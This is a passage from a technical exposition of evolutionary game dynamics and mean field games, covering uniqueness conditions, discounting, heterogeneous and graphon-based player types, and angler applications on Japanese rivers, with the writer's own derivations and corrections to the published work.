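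The factor disappears if players constantly replan and follow only the first moment of each plan, as in model predictive control. A direct estimate can then replace the expansion. Let K be the Lipschitz constant of payoffs in the state and R the largest payoff gap in any state. The population moves at a speed of at most 2 in total variation, and opportunities to switch change the value by at most Rh over the window. At the start of the window, V(t, x) therefore differs from U(x, μ(t)) by at most (K + R)h. As h goes to zero, the acceptance probabilities converge to those of the pairwise logit rule, and the population's path converges to the path under that rule over any fixed period.

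### When the game has only one solution

Bounded, Lipschitz payoffs guarantee that the pairwise equation has exactly one solution. Over long horizons, the mean field game needs a further condition to guarantee this, because expectations about the future can be self-fulfilling. The usual sufficient condition, which the mean field game literature calls monotonicity, is the inequality that defines negative semidefinite games.

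To see why it works, suppose that (V₁, μ₁) and (V₂, μ₂) are two solutions with the same initial population, and let

S(t) = ∫ (V₁ − V₂)(μ₁ − μ₂)(dx).

S is zero at time 0, when the populations agree, and at time T, when both value functions are zero. In between,

dS/dt = −∫ (U(x, μ₁) − U(x, μ₂))(μ₁ − μ₂)(dx) + Q,

where Q is what the players in each solution would lose by using their plans in the other one. The first term is nonnegative in a negative semidefinite game, and Q is never negative. Since S starts and ends at zero, Q must be zero throughout, so the plans are the same and so are the populations. Yoshioka and Tsujimura write that potential games satisfy the condition, but this is true only if the potential is concave.

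The coordination game with payoff x(m − 1/2), where m is the mean action, has a potential that is not concave. From a uniform start, the pairwise dynamic stays at the uniform distribution forever. In the mean field game this is also a solution, but there may be others. Let n = m − 1/2, and let v be the slope of the value function in x. Near the uniform distribution,

dn/dt = v/(24η) − n/2 and dv/dt = v/2 − n, with n(0) = 0 and v(T) = 0.

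At η = 0.05, these equations first have a nonzero solution when T reaches about 2.8. For longer horizons, the full game has at least two more solutions, which are mirror images of each other. If all players expect the mean to rise, high actions become valuable immediately, so players move to them and the mean rises.

### Anglers over a season

Yoshioka and Tsujimura applied both models to fishing for ayu, a popular river fish, on the Hii River. The first study is the source of the earlier angler example, which assumed fully grown fish. It covers the 120 days from 1 July, while the fish are still growing, and uses the payoff

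√(w(t)x) − (1 + A₂m)x/2,

where x and m are again an angler's own visiting rate and the mean rate, w(t) is the weight of the fish relative to its maximum, and A₂ is the strength of the surcharge for heavy fishing.

The data in this study concern only the fish. A member of the local fishery cooperative recorded the mean weight of catches from July to October. The paper dates these data to both 2020 and 2022. A logistic curve fitted to them has a maximum of 106 grams, a starting weight of 17 grams on 1 May and a growth rate of 0.0223 per day. On this curve, ayu grow from about 45 to 97 grams over the season. The study sets the payoff parameters so that costs and benefits are of similar size, without using data on how often people fish.

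Setting the slope of the payoff to zero gives the visiting rate at which everyone would be in Nash equilibrium.

| Surcharge A₂ | Nash rate on 1 July | Nash rate at the end of October |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.33 |

The simulations show the same pattern. Without the surcharge, anglers come much more often late in the season, which could leave fewer fish to spawn in autumn.

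At η = 0.01, the mean field game produced sharper distributions than the pairwise dynamic. This has a simple explanation. In the middle of a long game with constant payoffs, the population hardly changes and values fall at the same constant speed for every action. The value equation then implies, for any two actions,

V(x) − V(y) = (U(x) − U(y))/r,

where r is an average exit rate between 0 and 1. Value differences are therefore always larger than payoff differences, because a player benefits from a good action until leaving it. With strong noise r is close to 1/2, and values differ about twice as much as payoffs. With little noise, players rarely leave the best actions, so the factor can be much larger. Yoshioka and Tsujimura note that an earlier comparison by Barker, Degond and Wolfram found the opposite, but for a different kind of noise and a different objective.

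### A casting-net competition

In the second study, pairs of anglers compete for two hours to catch the most ayu with nets, and the best 10 to 20 per cent win awards. Here x is the total catch, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the payoff is

U(x, μ) = −B₁x² + B₂ ∫ |x − y| μ(dy) + max(0.2 − μ([x, 1]), 0).

The terms stand for effort, rivalry and the award. For each of three noise levels, a grid search over B₁, B₂ and κ found the combination whose stationary distribution under the pairwise dynamic best matched the mean and standard deviation of the observed catches.

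| | B₁ | B₂ | κ | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed catches | | | | 0.3247 | 0.3035 |
| η = 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.3024 | 0.3125 |
| η = 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3236 | 0.2996 |
| η = 0.10 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 1 | 0.3239 | 0.3036 |

(The published table also lists errors, which it labels as relative although they are absolute. For the two higher noise levels, it swaps the errors of the mean and the standard deviation.)

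The close match is weak evidence for the model, because three parameters were used to fit two numbers. All three fitted distributions have two peaks, but a mixture of skilled and unskilled pairs who do not respond to one another would also have two peaks. Matching a stationary distribution does not test the dynamics either, since several revision rules share the same rest points when κ = 0. Records of the same pairs over several years would be more informative, because they would show whether pairs with low payoffs change their behaviour more often. Even then, the model would still treat a catch as a choice, although it depends partly on luck.

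The two equations of the mean field game were solved in turn, and each new solution was mixed with the previous one, with a weight of 1/8 on the new one. At η = 0.05 and η = 0.10 this procedure converged within a few hundred rounds. Foresight shifted the distribution towards small catches, so short-sighted competitors spend too much effort on winning. At η = 0.01 the procedure failed for all three horizons tried (40, 80 and 160).

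Yoshioka and Tsujimura suggest a lack of monotonicity as a possible cause but leave open whether the payoff is monotone. It is, at least for states with a density. Let D be the difference between the distribution functions of μ and ν. The effort term drops out of the integral that defines the condition, and the rivalry term contributes −2B₂ ∫ D(x)² dx. Let α = 0.2 be the cutoff in the award term. A population's average award against itself is α²/2, whatever its distribution. By Young's inequality, the average award of μ players facing ν and that of ν players facing μ sum to at least α². The award term therefore also contributes at most zero.

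The game with this payoff thus has at most one solution for any horizon. The proof does not apply exactly to the slightly smoothed award used in the computations, but the failure probably comes from the iteration, where small errors in the values cause large errors in the switching rates when η is small.

### Discounting the future

Instead of shortening the horizon, Yoshioka lets players discount the future at a rate δ, in the paper that also introduced the q-exponential version based on payoff differences. Payoffs have weight δ, so that a constant payoff has the same value at any discount rate if the game lasts long enough. Players revise at rate 1 and choose a density over all actions at an entropy cost. For the ordinary exponential, the value equation is

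−∂V/∂t = δ(U − V) + η log ∫ exp((V(t, z) − V(t, x))/η) dz,

and the population follows the logit dynamic with V in place of U. Yoshioka argues heuristically that V approaches U as δ goes to infinity, provided that the other terms in the equation stay bounded.

The exponential case allows a proof. Subtracting the equations for two actions x and y makes the integral cancel, which leaves

V(t, x) − V(t, y) = δ ∫ₜᵀ e^(−(1+δ)(s−t)) (U(x, μ(s)) − U(y, μ(s))) ds.

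The extra 1 in the exponent appears because the current action stops mattering at the next revision. If payoffs are bounded and Lipschitz, the right side converges to the current payoff difference at every time before T as δ grows, with an error of order 1/δ.

At a stationary state the formula gives V(x) − V(y) = (U(x) − U(y))δ/(1 + δ). The state is therefore a logit equilibrium with noise level η(1 + 1/δ), or 2η when δ = 1. Here foresight makes the distribution flatter, unlike in the fisheries game. A patient player gives little weight to the short time before the next revision, but gives full weight to the control cost of choosing precisely. Whether forward-looking players are more or less concentrated thus depends on the relative weights of payoffs and control costs in the model.

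For the q-exponential, Yoshioka proves only that the value equation has at most one continuous generalised solution for a given population path. The numerical results support the limit. With q = 0.8 and two types of anglers, the largest gap between the game's densities and those of the short-sighted dynamic fell from 2.59 at δ = 1 to 0.32 at δ = 10 and 0.03 at δ = 100.

### Foresight with a limit on effort

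Yoshioka (2026), in *Forward-looking evolutionary game dynamics subject to exploration cost*, avoids the backward equation. Players value future payoffs as if the population were to stay where it is now, an approach that Yoshioka compares with one by Iijima and Oyama. The value function then depends only on the current state:

V(x, μ) = U(x, μ)δ/(1 + δ) + a term that is the same for all actions.

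The population follows the logit dynamic with V in place of U. Effort is limited as in the model of Yoshioka and Tanaka, so η adjusts until the relative entropy of the choice density with respect to the uniform density equals the limit ε.

Yoshioka proves that this dynamic has exactly one solution if δ is large enough. The payoff must be bounded and Lipschitz in both the action and the state, with finitely many peaks, each shaped like a parabola. The gap between its highest and lowest values and the noise level at which the limit binds must both stay above positive constants. The result does not require monotonicity, because players do not forecast the population.

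The discount rate δ does not affect behaviour in this model. Choices depend on δ and η only through η(1 + 1/δ), and the limit on effort determines that quantity from current payoffs. If δ changes, η changes to keep the quantity the same, and the population follows the same path. The theorem therefore holds for every positive δ.

Yoshioka also covers players who move from action x to a more valuable action y at rate (V(y) − V(x))/η and never move to a less valuable one. If they draw candidates from a fixed distribution over the interval, this is Smith's rule applied to values, although the paper calls it the Brown–von Neumann–Nash model. If they draw candidates from the population, it is the replicator dynamic applied to values. The cost of a rate a is a²/2, and there is also a fixed cost proportional to 1/η². Without that fixed cost, η could fall to zero as the remaining gains vanish. There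 is again exactly one solution for large δ. Values rank actions in the same order as payoffs, so under Smith's rule the rest points are still the Nash equilibria when payoffs are continuous in the action. The limit on effort changes only the speed of adjustment. As gains shrink, η falls and players react more strongly to each remaining gain.

### Players of different types

If players have fixed types with different payoff functions, the aggregate distribution can look quite different from that of a population in which everyone has the average payoff. Suppose half of the players have the payoff x and the other half have −x. The average payoff is zero for every action, so identical players with that payoff would choose uniformly. With η = 0.25, however, the aggregate density of the two types is 2.07 at both ends of the interval and 0.55 in the middle.

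Dai Zusai's *Evolutionary dynamics in heterogeneous populations* (2023) gives a general theory for finitely many actions and any distribution of types. The state becomes the joint distribution of actions and types. Zusai gives conditions for a unique solution and shows that stability results for potential games with identical players also hold when players differ.

The Lyapunov functions for the logit dynamic extend to populations with finitely many types and a continuum of actions. Let type i have population share sᵢ, noise level ηᵢ and density pᵢ, which integrates to sᵢ. Then dpᵢ/dt = sᵢℓᵢ − pᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the type's logit choice density. In a potential game, the potential plus Σᵢ ηᵢH(pᵢ) never decreases. If the inequality for negative semidefinite games holds when summed over types, Σᵢ ηᵢD(pᵢ‖sᵢℓᵢ) shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t). The earlier calculations apply to each type separately,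 except that the terms for changing payoffs must be summed over types.

One of Yoshioka's examples in the paper on discounting has two types of player, anglers with and without a licence. Both have the payoff √x minus a cost proportional to x and to total fishing, but the cost is higher for unlicensed anglers, who risk a penalty. The extra cost rises with the ratio of licensed to unlicensed anglers, because licensed anglers help to detect offenders. When the licensed share rises from 50 to 90 per cent, the Nash visiting rate of unlicensed anglers falls from 0.35 to 0.12, while that of licensed anglers stays near 0.42. The simulated distributions move in the same direction.

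### A network of types

With very many types, a function W(w, y), called a graphon, can describe how strongly type w influences type y. It is the limit of the tables of links in ever larger networks. In the Yoshioka model of 2025, types lie in [0,1] and the payoff of type y is

U(x, y, m) = ∫ u(x, w, m)W(w, y) dw,

where W is symmetric and u is a local payoff. The players are forward-looking, with discount rate δ, and respond to a discounted time average m of the population's path. In terms of the noise level η, the equations are

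V(x, y) = U(x, y, m) + (η/δ) log ∫ exp((V(z, y) − V(x, y))/η) dz,

m = (δ/(1 + δ))μ₀ + (1/(1 + δ)) × the logit choice based on V,

where μ₀ is the initial state. This is a stationary model, so the theorems concern its solution and not convergence over time.

Let payoffs lie between 0 and Ū and have Lipschitz constant K in the state. If all types share the same δ and η, Yoshioka proves that there is exactly one solution if

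2K exp(2Ū/η)/(η(1 + δ)) + (1 + exp(Ū/η))/δ < 1.

With K = Ū = 1 and η = 0.1, this requires δ to be about 10¹⁰, which leaves practically no foresight. A much weaker condition is enough. As in the previous models, V equals Uδ/(1 + δ) plus a term that is the same for all actions. Substituting this into the second equation leaves a single equation for m, whose right side is a contraction if

Kδ/(η(1 + δ)²) < 1.

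In the example, this holds when δ is above 7.9 or below 0.12. If η exceeds K/4, it holds for every discount rate.

As δ goes to infinity, V converges to the payoff at the initial state, because the time average m gives almost all its weight to the start. As δ goes to zero, the effective noise level η(1 + 1/δ) grows without limit and choices become uniform. Yoshioka applies the model to anglers on the upper Tedori River in Japan to study protected areas for a rare char. Each angler's type is their preferred fishing spot.

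### Types with a limit on effort

Yoshioka and Tanaka drop the foresight and combine a continuum of types with a limit ε on effort. Each type follows its own logit dynamic, and its noise level η solves

D(ℓ‖uniform) + ω/η = ε,

where ℓ is the type's logit choice density and ω/η is their correction term for flat payoffs. If payoffs lie between 0 and Ū, η stays between

ω/ε and (ω + √(ω² + 2εŪ²))/(2ε).

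The lower bound replaces the noise assumption in Yoshioka's forward-looking model. Yoshioka and Tanaka prove that exactly one solution exists if payoffs are bounded, Lipschitz in the action, the state and the type, and not too flat. If payoffs are also Lipschitz in the Wasserstein distance, a single player of each type has a unique random path, and its distribution matches the population equation.

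Their test case has the payoff

U(x, y, μ) = (0.4 + 0.6 ∫ yw m(w) dw)x − x²/2,

where m(w) is the mean action of type w. Higher types respond more strongly to others and also influence others more. The equilibrium is easy to find by hand. If I = ∫ w m(w) dw, then type y plays 0.4 + 0.6yI, which implies I = 0.2 + 0.2I and so I = 0.25. Type y therefore plays 0.4 + 0.15y in the Nash equilibrium.

With ε = 1 and no correction term, the simulated means differ from these values by less than 0.000002. The payoff is quadratic, so each logit density is almost a normal curve, and errors in the two directions cancel in the mean. An effort of 1 corresponds to η = 0.0079 and a standard deviation of 0.089 within each type, so the close match in means does not show that individual players are close to equilibrium. With ω = 0.01, the means are still within 0.0013 of the Nash actions, but the correction term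 uses 48 per cent of the limit and the standard deviation rises to 0.145.
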